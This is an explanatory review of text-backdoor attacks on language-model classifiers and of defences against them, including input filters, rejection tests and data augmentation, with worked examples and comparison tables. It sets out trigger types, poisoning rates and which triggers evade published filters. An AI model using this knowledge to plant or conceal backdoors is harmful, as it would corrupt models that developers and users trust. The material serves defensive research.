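# Defences against text backdoors, and whether they remove a language model's reliance on non-robust features

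## What is a text backdoor, and what does a defence against it have to achieve?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a rule, learned during training, that makes the model give an output chosen by an attacker whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. On inputs without the trigger the model behaves normally, so an owner who checks it on ordinary examples finds nothing wrong. In a text backdoor the trigger is a word, a phrase, a sentence structure or a style of writing. The attacks studied in the research literature usually target classifiers, which are models that sort texts into categories. Examples include spam filters, detectors of abusive comments, and sentiment classifiers, which decide whether a review is favourable. Models that write text can carry backdoors too, but *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu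 and colleagues, 2023) found that work on defences had mostly focused on classifiers instead.

Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in 2017, in image recognition. One early example was a road-sign model that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the trigger was on it. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (Dai and Chen, 2019) extended the attack to text. The attack is practical because few developers train a language model from scratch. Most download a model that someone else has trained and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for one task. That dataset often comes from public sources or paid crowdworkers. Anyone who can alter the downloaded model or part of the dataset can plant a backdoor without access to the developer's computers.

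### From a poisoned review to a wrong verdict

Suppose a sentiment classifier is trained on 10,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative (the size and balance that Dai and Chen used). An attacker wants negative reviews to pass as positive. They pick 100 negative reviews, insert a trigger, the meaningless string "cf", somewhere in each, and change the labels to positive. "Positive" is the target label, the output the attacker wants for any text with the trigger. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, is 1%.

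The developer then trains the classifier as usual, adjusting its parameters to minimise the total error. Cheng and colleagues write this total as the error on the clean reviews, measured against their true labels, plus the error on the poisoned reviews, measured against the target label. A model with low error on both has learned the task and the backdoor together.

A toy model shows why poisoning can make a classifier respond to a trigger without changing how it treats other reviews. Suppose the classifier gives every word a weight, adds the weights up to a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability of "positive" with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). A typical negative review scores −4, which gives a probability of 1.8%. The poisoned reviews also score about −4 at first, but they are labelled positive, so training raises the weight of every word in them. Thousands of clean negative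 reviews push the weight of a word like "dull" back down. No clean review contains "cf", so its weight keeps rising until it outweighs everything else in the review. When that weight reaches +9, a poisoned review scores +5 and has a 99.3% probability of being positive, while clean reviews score the same as they would have without the poisoning.

Real language models behave much like this, although they do not add up word weights. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) planted a backdoor in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, using "cf", "bb" and three similar strings as triggers. The model gave a test sentence that called a film "lifeless" a 0.10% chance of being positive. Adding "cf" in front of "lifeless" raised that chance to 100%.

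Attackers deliberately choose a rare string as the trigger. Kurita and colleagues point out that a trigger as common as "the" would activate the backdoor in innocent texts and expose the attack, and that later training would overwrite the backdoor. Clean text hardly ever contains "cf", which makes the trigger easy to plant and also means that fine-tuning on clean text barely changes how the model represents it. A developer therefore cannot count on such fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

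### Four kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a rare word, but Dai and Chen used a whole sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie last weekend". They inserted it at random positions in the training reviews, sometimes in the middle of another sentence. This taught the classifier to respond to the trigger anywhere, so they could place it where it read naturally during an attack. With 1% of the data poisoned, the model classified about 95% of triggered negative reviews as positive, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed within two percentage points of a clean model's.

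A third kind of trigger is a sentence structure rather than fixed words. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used a paraphrasing program to turn sentences such as "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The trigger is a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a subject, a predicate and a full stop. They chose this pattern because, of the twenty that the program handled well, it was the rarest in their training data. The attack success rate exceeded 90%. The poisoning rates, at 20% to 30%, were much higher than Dai and Chen's, but they were chosen to make the attack as strong as possible while lowering accuracy by less than two points, so they are not the lowest rates that would work.

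The fourth kind of trigger is style. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) rewrote training examples in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare, tweets, poetry or song lyrics, and chose as the trigger whichever style the victim model could best distinguish from ordinary text. Because style is such an abstract feature, they also trained the model on a second task, identifying the poisoned examples, to help it retain the feature. This assumes a stronger attacker than the film-review example does, because the attacker must run the training rather than only add examples to someone else's data.

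All of these attackers face a trade-off between making a trigger distinctive to the model and keeping it hidden from people. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, found that random words made precise triggers but readers were likely to notice them, while common phrases escaped notice but also appeared when no attack was intended. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) describes the same trade-off for styles, where a distinctive style such as the Bible's may work better as a trigger but is easier to spot as an outlier.

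The triggers used to test defences have changed little since 2021. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) includes the syntactic and style triggers among its test attacks. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses rare tokens, a fixed four-word phrase and the same syntactic pattern as *Hidden Killer*. It puts triggers in 10% of the examples outside the target class, which is 5% of all examples in a balanced two-class dataset, so poisoning rates from different papers are not always directly comparable.

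### Dirty labels and clean labels

In all the attacks above except some of the style-based ones, the attacker relabels the poisoned examples. This is called the dirty-label setting. A person who reads the training data may notice the wrong labels, such as a negative review marked "positive". In the clean-label setting, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label. For example, the attacker inserts "cf" into positive reviews and leaves them marked as positive. A check for wrong labels doesn't find these examples because their labels are correct.

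A clean-label attack is weaker, and the toy model gives a rough idea of how much. The push that one training example gives to the weight of "cf" equals the gap between the example's label (1 for positive) and the probability that the model already assigns to that label. A negative review with a score of −4, relabelled as positive, leaves a gap of 0.982. A genuine positive review with a score of +4 leaves a gap of 0.018, because the model already predicts the label from the review's praise. Its push is about 55 times weaker. This suggests that clean-label attacks need more poisoned examples, or triggers that are harder for the model to ignore.

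### Two measurements

Researchers describe a backdoored classifier by two numbers. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that receive the target output. (Some papers call it the label flip rate.)

Suppose a tester runs the invented classifier on 20 reviews, ten positive and ten negative. To measure the ASR, the tester inserts "cf" into each negative review and counts how many the classifier labels positive. Suppose the developer then adds a simple defence, a filter that deletes unfamiliar words before the classifier receives the text.

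| | No defence | With the word filter |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews judged correctly | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Negative reviews judged correctly | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| **Clean accuracy** | 18/20 = 90% | 17/20 = 85% |
| Negative reviews with "cf" judged positive | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| **ASR** | 9/10 = 90% | 2/10 = 20% |

The ASR excludes positive reviews because including them would count correct classifications as successful attacks. Without any attack, a clean classifier with the same 90% accuracy would label nine of the ten positive reviews positive, and one of the ten negative reviews by mistake, giving an "attack success" of 10 out of 20, or 50%.

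The filter has cut the ASR by 70 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5 points. Cheng and colleagues use these two differences as the basic measure of a defence in their survey. A low ASR should be compared with the error rate on the same texts without the trigger, and an ASR of zero is usually unattainable. The remaining 20% here comes from two reviews, and if the filtered classifier also misjudges those two when "cf" is absent, the trigger has no effect left. In the experiments of Kurita and colleagues, an unpoisoned BERT classifier labelled 4.2% of the negative test sentences positive when they contained the trigger strings. The simplest attack raised that to 100% and lowered clean accuracy only from 92.9% to 91.5%.

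The ASR is also a problem for style triggers, because a program that rewrites a review in biblical English may change what it says about the film. If the rewritten review is now favourable, "positive" is the right answer, but the tester counts it as a successful attack. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) suggests that changes like this may explain part of the reported success.

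### Cues, correlations, shortcuts and non-robust features

Nobody planted most of the odd rules that classifiers follow. Four terms for them run together in the literature, and they describe different things.

A surface cue is a piece of text that a writer could change without changing what the text means for the task. In sentiment classification, the choice between "film" and "movie" is a surface cue because swapping them doesn't change the reviewer's opinion.

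A spurious correlation is a fact about a dataset. Say that the positive reviews came from a magazine whose critics write "film", and the negative ones from a forum whose members write "movie". In this collection "film" predicts a positive label, though in general it does not. (The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) draws the line more widely. It counts any correlation between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the task as intended, even one that holds in the world at large.)

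A shortcut is a trained model's reliance on a spurious correlation in its training data. For example, a classifier uses a shortcut if it calls "a dull film" positive because of the word "film". Another classifier trained on the same reviews might ignore the word, even though the correlation is also in its data.

A non-robust feature is a pattern that helps to predict the label on ordinary data, but that a change to the text can reverse without changing the true label. The formal definition considers the worst change allowed. Suppose that reviews with an exclamation of the form "How ... this is" are mostly praise. Qi and colleagues illustrate their work on style with two equally negative sentences, "This is an infuriating film" and "How dreadful this movie is". A classifier that relies on the exclamation would call the second positive. A non-robust feature can still be relevant to the task.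 The word "excellent" is real evidence of a good review, but it is non-robust if replacing it with a less familiar word of praise flips the classifier's verdict.

Another experiment in the same work suggests how common such weaknesses are in models without a backdoor. Qi and colleagues restyled sentences from a standard sentiment test set that BERT had judged correctly, and BERT got 91% of them wrong after restyling. This figure somewhat overstates the attack's success, because they tried several styles and rewrites for each sentence until one worked, and some rewrites may again have changed the sentiment. Even a much lower rate would be high for a model that nobody had tampered with.

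In these terms, "cf" is a surface cue, the 100 poisoned reviews create a spurious correlation between "cf" and the positive label, and the backdoored model has learned a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* and *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2024) both describe backdoors this way. The attacker makes the correlation perfect and knows about it in advance.

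### Three goals for a defence

A defence can aim to stop this trigger from working, to remove the learned backdoor from the model, or to stop the model from relying on surface cues. Evidence that a defence achieves an earlier aim can easily be mistaken for evidence that it achieves a later one. To distinguish the three, suppose that the invented classifier has the backdoor and also treats "film" as praise. When a tester replaces "movie" with "film" in the ten negative test reviews, the classifier labels five of them positive.

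The word filter stops the trigger from reaching the model. It succeeds if the whole system misclassifies triggered texts no more often than the same texts without the trigger, while accuracy on clean texts holds up. The model itself is unchanged, so it still fails if it receives "cf" directly, and replacing "movie" with "film" still changes five verdicts out of ten. Many defences are of this type. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) notes that defences more often change the texts than the model's parameters, and that none of those it compared worked against every attack.

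Removing the backdoor means changing the model, or training it so that it never learns the link between trigger and target. *NCL* (2023), which claims to be the first text defence to cleanse the model instead of looking for the trigger, targets that link. To check whether a removal worked, a tester switches off every filter, gives the model triggered text and compares it with a twin trained on the same data without the poison. If the two make errors equally often, this backdoor is gone as far as the test can show, though the model may still misclassify the five "film" reviews, as the twin would. Defenders outside the laboratory cannot run this test because they do not know the trigger, so they have to judge a method by how it did on backdoors that researchers planted themselves. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal without damage to normal performance remains unsolved, and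 that a defender who has repaired a model cannot be certain that it is clean.

Checking whether a defence has ended a model's reliance on surface cues requires tests without a trigger. In one test, the tester changes cues that nobody planted, such as replacing "movie" with "film" or an exclamation with a statement, while keeping the opinion the same, and counts how many verdicts flip. A second test compares accuracy on reviews where the cue agrees with the label and on reviews where it points the wrong way, such as negative reviews that say "film". A model that no longer relies on the cue is about equally accurate on both. ASR for one planted trigger doesn't measure this reliance, and clean accuracy can mislead because a model that uses the shortcut also scores well on a test set from the same magazine and forum as its training data. Even the tests without a trigger give only partial evidence,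 because testers can only vary the cues they think of.

In principle, achieving the last goal would also achieve the others, because a model that used no surface cues would ignore "cf" as well. The exception is a trigger that is part of a text's content; Liu and colleagues mention backdoors that respond to future events. Achieving the other goals does not guarantee the last. Detection, which means finding out whether a model or a text is compromised, is best seen as a means, since a developer who has found a backdoor still has to decide what to do with the model. *Expose Before You Defend* (2024) lists the detection of backdoored models and of triggered samples as functions separate from removal.

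Whether a defence should go beyond the first goal is disputed. On one view, blocking a trigger treats only a symptom, because the classifier uses any pattern that predicts the label and will go on using those the filter lets through. Reese and colleagues give this view some support, since they found that models develop "natural" trojans from misleading regularities in clean data, which an attacker may be able to exploit just like planted ones. The opposing view is that security only requires taking away the attacker's control. Liu and colleagues define the purpose of a defence as neutralising the threat, measured by ASR and accuracy on benign inputs. By that standard, a classifier that relies too heavily on the word "film" is an ordinary imperfect classifier. This view also has a practical argument behind it, since a planted trigger is fixed in advance and works on almost any input, whereas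 someone who attacks a clean model usually has to search for a new alteration for each text, as Qi and colleagues note in *Hidden Killer*. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether an attacker who has lost the planted trigger can find a natural one that is nearly as easy to use and as reliable.

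## How does removing triggers from the input work, and which triggers does it miss?

The easiest way to stop a trigger is to change the text before it reaches the model, leaving the model itself unchanged. The simplest versions need no training data, no knowledge of the attack and no access to the model's parameters, so they suit a company that has downloaded a finished classifier or rents one from a provider. However, each method relies on an assumption about what triggers look like, and fails when that assumption is wrong.

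### Deleting words that do not fit

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, observed that almost all text attacks of the time inserted a word or sentence unrelated to the text around it. Their filter, also called ONION, rests on the assumption that such an insertion makes the text less fluent. It measures fluency by perplexity, which is calculated from the probability a language model (here GPT-2) assigns to each successive word. If the geometric mean of these probabilities is 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Because the mean is geometric, a single very improbable word can greatly raise the perplexity of a short sentence.

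ONION first computes the perplexity of the whole sentence, p0. It then deletes the first word, computes the perplexity of what is left, p1, puts the word back, and repeats this for every other word. The suspicion score of word *i* is

f_i = p0 − p_i

A large positive score means the sentence reads much more smoothly without the word. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier.

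Take the sentence "Kowalczyk's film is a cf dull mess", with an invented perplexity of 420.

| Word deleted | Perplexity without it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kowalczyk's | 290 | 130 |
| film | 455 | −35 |
| is | 510 | −90 |
| a | 440 | −20 |
| cf | 150 | 270 |
| dull | 400 | 20 |
| mess | 430 | −10 |

With a threshold of 100, ONION deletes the trigger "cf" and mistakenly deletes the surname, which is harmless but rare. The classifier receives "film is a dull mess" and can still tell that the review is negative. A threshold of 200 would have kept the surname, but also any trigger that scored 150. Qi and colleagues choose the threshold by testing several on clean examples and taking the lowest one that leaves accuracy intact.

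Mistakes like the one with the surname are common. On SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, ONION deleted an average of 0.63 words from each clean sentence, and most of the wrongly deleted words were rare. From one triggered sentence it removed both the trigger "mn" and the word "screen". Qi and colleagues considered the damage negligible, since clean accuracy fell by only about one point on average over three datasets, while the ASR fell by 56. But in their breakdown, the classifier was right on 90% of the clean sentences that lost no words and 83% of those that lost one, although sentences with rare words may be harder to classify anyway.

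Deleting rare words does more damage when the classifier needs those words to label the text correctly. In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested ONION on classifiers of abusive language, where the attacker wants abuse to pass as inoffensive. ONION failed to stop 52% of tweets with a rare-word trigger, compared with 3% to 8% of reviews in their sentiment tests. They explain that insults are also rare words, so ONION deletes them along with the trigger, and the classifier then calls the remaining text inoffensive.

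ONION works poorly against a whole inserted sentence for a different reason. In "I watched this 3D movie", every word fits its neighbours, so deleting any one of them hardly changes the perplexity. In tests by Qi and colleagues on SST-2, ONION lowered the ASR of a BERT backdoored with this trigger only from 100% to about 76%. A syntactic trigger gives ONION no inserted words to remove, because the trigger is the structure of the whole sentence. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes ONION as mainly effective against inserted trigger words.

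### Deleting the words that decide the verdict

Other methods use the classifier's computation rather than the text's fluency to find triggers. If a trigger can change the classifier's prediction, it must contribute more to that prediction than the other words do. These methods rely on this influence being concentrated in a few words.

Backdoor keyword identification (BKI) applies this idea to training data. It scores how much each word affects the model's prediction and finds words that are both influential and frequent across the dataset. Before the final training, it discards the examples that contain those words. Because BKI needs the training data, someone who has only the finished model can't use it.

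AttDef (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023, *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*) edits the input while the model is in use. It traces the predicted label's score backwards through the network and divides it among the input words. It then replaces each word whose share exceeds a threshold with a blank placeholder, and the same backdoored model classifies the masked text.

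However, words that are legitimate evidence can also have high influence, as "dull" should in "a dull mess", and masking them lowers accuracy on clean text. To limit this, AttDef first passes each text through ELECTRA, a language model trained to detect replaced words, and masks words only in the texts that ELECTRA flags. AttDef lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 by 7.4 points without this check and by 1.8 points with it. The check works less well on other kinds of text. ELECTRA flagged 24% of clean sentences in SST-2, but 74% of clean tweets and 93% of the full-length film reviews in the IMDB dataset.

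Averaged over four datasets, AttDef lowered the attack success rate by 48 percentage points and ONION lowered it by 44. The rate started near 100%, so about half of the attacks still succeeded against either defence. AttDef's small lead comes entirely from one dataset.

| Reduction in ASR (points) | ONION | AttDef |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (short review sentences) | 44.9 | 50.7 |
| OLID (tweets, some offensive) | 63.5 | 24.4 |
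| AG News (news summaries) | 68.9 | 66.9 |
| IMDB (full-length reviews) | 0.1 | 51.3 |

Li and colleagues attribute ONION's collapse on IMDB to the length of the reviews, and arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose that GPT-2 gives ordinary words a probability of 1/50 and a trigger a probability of 1/100,000. Deleting the trigger from a text of 20 words lowers the perplexity from 73 to 50, a score of 23. In a text of 230 words, the perplexity falls from 51.7 to 50, a score of only 1.7. But harmless words also score lower in longer texts, so a threshold tuned on long reviews should partly compensate. Yang and colleagues stopped more than 90% of rare-word attacks on the same dataset with ONION, so the choice of threshold probably matters as much as the length of the text.

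An attacker could weaken AttDef by spreading a trigger's influence over several words. AttDef did poorly on tweets, where the attack inserted three trigger words into each tweet, so they shared the influence that AttDef looks for. When Li and colleagues inserted only one, AttDef reduced ASR by 61 points instead of 24. One attack on SST-2 inserted a sentence, which spread its influence over five words, and AttDef reduced that attack's ASR by only 23 points. Li and colleagues limit their claims to fixed, inserted triggers.

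A more recent method, from *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025), multiplies two scores for each word. The first is how much attention the word receives from the other words inside the network, compared with the average word. The second is how strongly a small change to the word's internal representation would change the model's prediction. The highest product in a text is the text's anomaly score. If it exceeds a threshold, the defence inserts or changes one or two characters in the suspect word instead of deleting it. A trigger such as "cf" might become "cxf", which the model was not trained to treat as a trigger. If the suspect word is an ordinary one, a person can usually still read it with one wrong letter.

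Das and colleagues tested their method on 27 combinations of model, attack and dataset. The attack success rate (ASR) was 9% or lower in all but one, where it was 20%. With ONION, it ranged from 3% to 21%. Many of the method's rates are exactly zero, which is hard to believe unless the test excludes reviews the classifier misjudges anyway. The main tests also used the triggers the method was built for. Das and colleagues assume that attackers use short, rare words because readers would notice longer triggers, but a fluent sentence about a 3D film is arguably less noticeable in a review than "cf".

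### Rewriting the whole text

A defender who does not know which words to suspect can replace them all. In back-translation, a program translates the text into another language and then back into English. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) spells out the assumption behind this: paraphrasing destroys triggers, while ordinary texts keep their meaning. A related method rewrites every sentence into one very common structure, a subject followed by a predicate, in order to erase a syntactic trigger. (Defenders can also paraphrase training data, which affects what the model learns in the first place.)

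*Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed results, measuring the share of triggered texts that each kind of rewriting detected. On SST-2 with BERT, back-translation through French caught 28% of sentences with a rare-word trigger, 1.4% of those with an inserted sentence, and between 0.3% and 9.5% of those with a syntactic trigger, depending on which of five syntactic triggers was used. Rewriting into a common structure caught more of the syntactic triggers, from 21% to 52%. These are detection rates, not ASRs, so subtracting them from 100 doesn't give figures that can be compared with those in other papers. The rates are still very low for a method that changes the entire text.

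Back-translation probably misses some triggers because a good translation preserves them. A faithful translator will carry the meaning of the inserted sentence "I watched this 3D movie" into French and back. French also has subordinate clauses, so a sentence that begins with "when" will probably still begin with "when" after the round trip. A less faithful rewrite would remove more triggers, but it would also be more likely to change the opinion the classifier is meant to judge. Results also vary with the dataset. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries, back-translation caught 54% of the texts with the inserted sentence.

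Researchers still use back-translation to test attacks on newer models. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) uses Chinese as the intermediate language and tests attacks on Qwen2 and Llama 3. *The Model Plants the Trigger* and *Probe before You Talk* use German. *Probe before You Talk* compares the model's responses to the original input and its back-translation, and concludes that the method lacks generality because it assumes a certain form of trigger.

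None of these comparisons tests paraphrasing by a large language model. Such a model could restate a text far more freely than a translation program, and telling it to use short, plain sentences should disrupt most triggers based on syntax or style. But telling it to preserve the meaning would also lead it to keep an inserted trigger sentence, and a free paraphrase can weaken or strengthen the opinion in a review. Anyone testing this would have to check that the original labels still fit the paraphrases, because otherwise a changed prediction might have nothing to do with the trigger.

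### Rejecting inputs whose verdict will not change

Some defences test a text instead of cleaning it. They alter the text and reject it if the classifier's prediction changes too little. The reasoning is that the prediction for a review normally depends on many words and changes when enough of them change, whereas a trigger overrides everything else. When Yang and colleagues inserted the trigger "cf" into texts made of 200 random words, a backdoored classifier labelled 99.6% of them positive.

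*Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) summarises STRIP as a defence that perturbs several copies of the input in different ways and calculates the entropy (uncertainty) of the classifier's predictions. If the classifier gives the copies of a clean review a 70% probability of being positive, each prediction has an entropy of 0.88 bits. If it gives the copies of a triggered review a 99% probability, the entropy is 0.08 bits, and STRIP rejects the review.

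This only works if the trigger stays in the copies. STRIP's text version replaces a fixed share of the words, and its designers assumed that attackers would insert several triggers, so that at least one would remain. Yang and colleagues inserted only one. If STRIP replaces 40% of the words, a single "cf" disappears from about 40% of the copies, and the average entropy in the example rises to 0.40 bits, which might be mistaken for the entropy of a clean text. STRIP missed between 1% and 48% of triggered reviews in their sentiment tests, depending on the attack and the dataset.

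RAP, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, avoids this by adding a word instead of replacing any. The defender first chooses a label to protect, the one an attacker would most likely want, such as "positive". Next, the defender picks a rare word and adjusts only the vector that represents it in the model, until inserting the word lowers the probability of "positive" in clean positive reviews by a moderate amount. If *d* is the drop for one review, the training minimises

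max(0, c_low − d) + max(0, d − c_up)

The first term penalises drops below a lower limit, such as 0.1. The second penalises drops above an upper limit, because a word that causes too large a drop might also affect triggered reviews.

RAP classifies each text twice, with and without the special word. Adding the word might lower the predicted probability that a clean review is positive from 0.95 to 0.78, but lower a triggered review's only from 0.99 to 0.98. RAP rejects the triggered review because its probability barely moved. The defender sets the threshold using clean examples. If they are willing to reject 1% of clean positive texts, they choose the drop that 99% of those texts exceed. RAP also takes little computation, since it needs two predictions per text, while ONION needs 231 perplexity calculations for a 230-word review.

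In Yang and colleagues' own sentiment tests, RAP let through at most 1.4% of triggered reviews, including those with inserted sentences, while rejecting about 1% of clean ones. Other researchers have not matched this. With BERT on SST-2, Das and colleagues measured an attack success rate under RAP of 0.2% for a simple rare-word attack but 100% for the stronger rare-word attack of Kurita and colleagues. Yang and colleagues had reported good results against that stronger attack on other datasets. Differences between implementations may explain the discrepancy, but such inconsistent results make RAP hard to rely on. Yang and colleagues also point out that an attacker who knows about RAP could train the model to be as stable on clean texts as on triggered ones, which would remove the difference that RAP measures.

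The token-substitution method of Li and colleagues uses a similar test but does more to keep the trigger in place. It leaves punctuation, rare words and grammatical words such as "when" and "if" untouched, and replaces common content words with words that the classifier associates with a different label. For example, the triggered sentence "when you're in mind by heart, his story is in pain" becomes "when you're in anger by void, his rumor sucks in pain". If the classifier still confidently labels the sentence positive in more than eight of ten such trials, the method flags it as triggered. With BERT on SST-2, this caught 94% to 99% of sentences with syntactic triggers and all sentences with rare-word or inserted-sentence triggers.

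The method assumes that triggers sit in words that carry little meaning, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when they don't. A style such as biblical English seems to break this assumption, because it also affects the choice of content words. The method also flags harmless sentences: judging by their figures, about 14 of every 100 clean sentences for one of the syntactic triggers. If one sentence in a thousand carried the trigger, a defender would reject roughly 140 harmless sentences to catch it. A writer whose sentence is wrongly rejected gets no result from the model, whereas they usually still get one when ONION wrongly deletes a word.

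### Four defences compared

Papers that propose a defence choose their own attacks and thresholds, so a comparison under shared conditions is more useful. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran four of these methods as baselines in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, which proposes a defence that changes how the model trains. They poisoned 5% of the examples for the word and sentence triggers, and 20% for the syntactic trigger and for a mixture in which each poisoned example contained one of the three triggers at random. The table gives the ASR (%) for BERT on SST-2.

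| | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Syntactic | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.81 | 99.78 | 95.83 | 96.84 |
| ONION | 18.75 | 92.76 | 93.31 | 69.47 |
| BKI | 13.93 | 99.89 | 94.41 | 61.22 |
| STRIP | 18.75 | 97.48 | 95.94 | 62.15 |
| RAP | 19.08 | 78.18 | 50.47 | 49.64 |
| Model trained on clean data | 11.18 | 21.93 | 25.22 | 20.61 |

The realistic target for a defence is the last row of the table, not zero. All four defences come within eight points of it against rare-word triggers, but none comes within fifty against an inserted sentence. BKI and STRIP have almost no effect on the sentence and syntactic triggers, and ONION has little. RAP does best on both, but a syntactic trigger still works half the time against it.

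ONION's result for the mixture is 69%, close to the 68% average of its three other results. When an attacker plants several triggers, ONION therefore removes the rare words but leaves the rest.

The results differ on the study's other two datasets. On AG News, ONION did much better against the inserted sentence, leaving an ASR of 39%, but it left 97% for the syntactic trigger. RAP, by far the best defence on SST-2, left 96% on AG News. Even rare words succeeded more than half the time on AG News against every defence except ONION. On offensive tweets, ONION lowered clean accuracy from about 83% to 74%, which fits the explanation that it deletes insults. No method on the list handled the syntactic trigger on all three datasets.

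A larger model did not help. Liu and colleagues repeated the ONION test with Llama-2-7B, which has about sixty times as many parameters as BERT. On SST-2, the ASR was 27% for rare words, 99% for the inserted sentence and 95% for the syntactic trigger. ONION's effect on more recent attacks is similarly uneven. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tested it on AG News, where one attack's ASR fell to between 26% and 50%, depending on the model, while two others stayed at 98% or higher.

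### A filter in front of an intact backdoor

All these methods except BKI, which changes the data before training, operate while the model is in use and leave the backdoor in its weights. RAP edits the vector of one rare word, but that vector plays no part in linking the trigger to the target label. Even when AttDef uses the training data to list likely triggers, it still sends the masked text to the poisoned model.

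In Qi and colleagues' own analysis of ONION, the filter failed to delete the trigger from 222 of 912 triggered test sentences, and the classifier gave all 222 the target label. It gave that label to 18% of the 690 sentences from which ONION did delete the trigger. ONION reduced how often the trigger reached the classifier but left the backdoor itself unchanged.

A defender can argue that a backdoor nobody can activate does no harm, and for rare words this argument is fairly strong. Suppose a spammer tries five different messages, each with the 18.75% chance of success that the table shows for ONION. If the attempts are independent, at least one gets through 65% of the time, compared with 45% at the clean model's 11.18% rate. The filter has removed most of the advantage the backdoor gave the attacker, with much less computation than retraining.

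The reply is much weaker when the attacker can choose the trigger. ONION, STRIP and RAP are published, so an attacker who has read about them will use an inserted sentence or a syntactic pattern instead of "cf". Security then depends on the worst column in the table, not the average. A defender could run several filters together, but their false alarms and computing time would add up, and on some datasets all of them miss the same syntactic trigger.

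The filter must also run on every copy of the model and check everything the model reads. A developer who shares the weights, or fine-tunes them for a new product, passes on the backdoor without the filter. *The Model Plants the Trigger* studies backdoors in which the trigger appears in the model's own earlier answers, so a filter that checks only the user's messages would miss it.

The triggers these filters miss mostly read like ordinary language, and so do cues that nobody planted. ONION is unlikely to delete "film" from a review, because the word is common and fits its sentence. AttDef might mask "film" if the classifier relied on it heavily enough, but it would mask a real sentiment word like "dull" for the same reason.

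## How does data augmentation weaken a backdoor?

A developer who controls the training can use data augmentation to try to keep the model from learning the backdoor, whereas a filter on the input leaves the backdoor in the model. The developer adds altered copies of the training examples, for instance with some words deleted or whole sentences paraphrased, and trains on the expanded dataset. This suits cases where an attacker has supplied part of the dataset but does not run the training.

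Augmentation can weaken a backdoor by destroying the trigger in the poisoned examples, or by adding texts that contain the trigger but have other labels, which weakens its link to the target label. It can also train the model to represent a text and its altered copies in the same way, so that a trigger found in only one of them no longer affects the prediction. These effects differ in strength, by amounts that can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

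### Destroying the trigger

Suppose a dataset of 10,000 reviews includes 1,000 poisoned ones, which are negative reviews with the trigger "cf" inserted and the label changed to "positive". Before training, a program randomly deletes 10% of the words in every review. Each "cf" has a 90% chance of remaining, so about 900 poisoned reviews keep the trigger. The other 100 or so become ordinary negative reviews with the wrong label. If the developer keeps the original reviews alongside the altered copies, the model trains on about 1,900 reviews containing the trigger.

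If a program randomly deletes 10% of the words, about 900 of 1,000 one-word triggers survive, which is far more than an attacker needs. Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, raised the attack success rate (ASR) to 100% with fewer than 300 mislabelled examples in a training set of about 60,000. To reduce 1,000 triggers to 300, the program would have to delete 70% of the words, which would leave little of the reviews. Longer triggers are more fragile, and a five-word sentence survives whole in only 59% of the copies (0.9⁵), though a model may also respond to fragments of it.

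The same alterations work better on incoming texts than on training data, because each destroyed trigger stops an attack. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* tests this on a classifier of toxic comments whose backdoor activates only when several trigger words occur together. Deleting one character from 30% of the content words lowered the ASR from 99% to 34%, and replacing the words with synonyms lowered it to 23%. Accuracy fell by one or two points. If the trigger has three words, the chance that all three survive is 0.7³, or 34%, which is very close to the result for character deletion. In training, however, the same survival rate would leave 340 of 1,000 triggers intact, which may be enough to plant the backdoor.

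### Diluting the link between trigger and label

In the poisoned dataset every review with "cf" has the label "positive", so p(target | trigger) is 1.0. Now suppose the developer adds 1,000 reviews that contain "cf" and have correct labels, 500 positive and 500 negative:

p(target | trigger) = (1,000 + 500) / (1,000 + 1,000) = 0.75

If the added reviews are split evenly between positive and negative, the probability approaches 0.5 slowly and is still 0.55 after 9,000 additions. It reaches 0.5 after only 1,000 additions if they are all negative.

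Even 0.75 is too optimistic for a dirty-label attack, because the attacker only targets negative reviews. Among negative reviews with "cf", 1,000 are labelled "positive" and 500 "negative", so the target label still has a two-to-one majority. Dilution should work much better against a clean-label attack, where the attacker's 1,000 examples are genuine positive reviews. The only negative reviews with "cf" are then the 500 that the developer added, all correctly labelled, so a model that uses both the trigger and the rest of the text should not label a triggered negative review positive.

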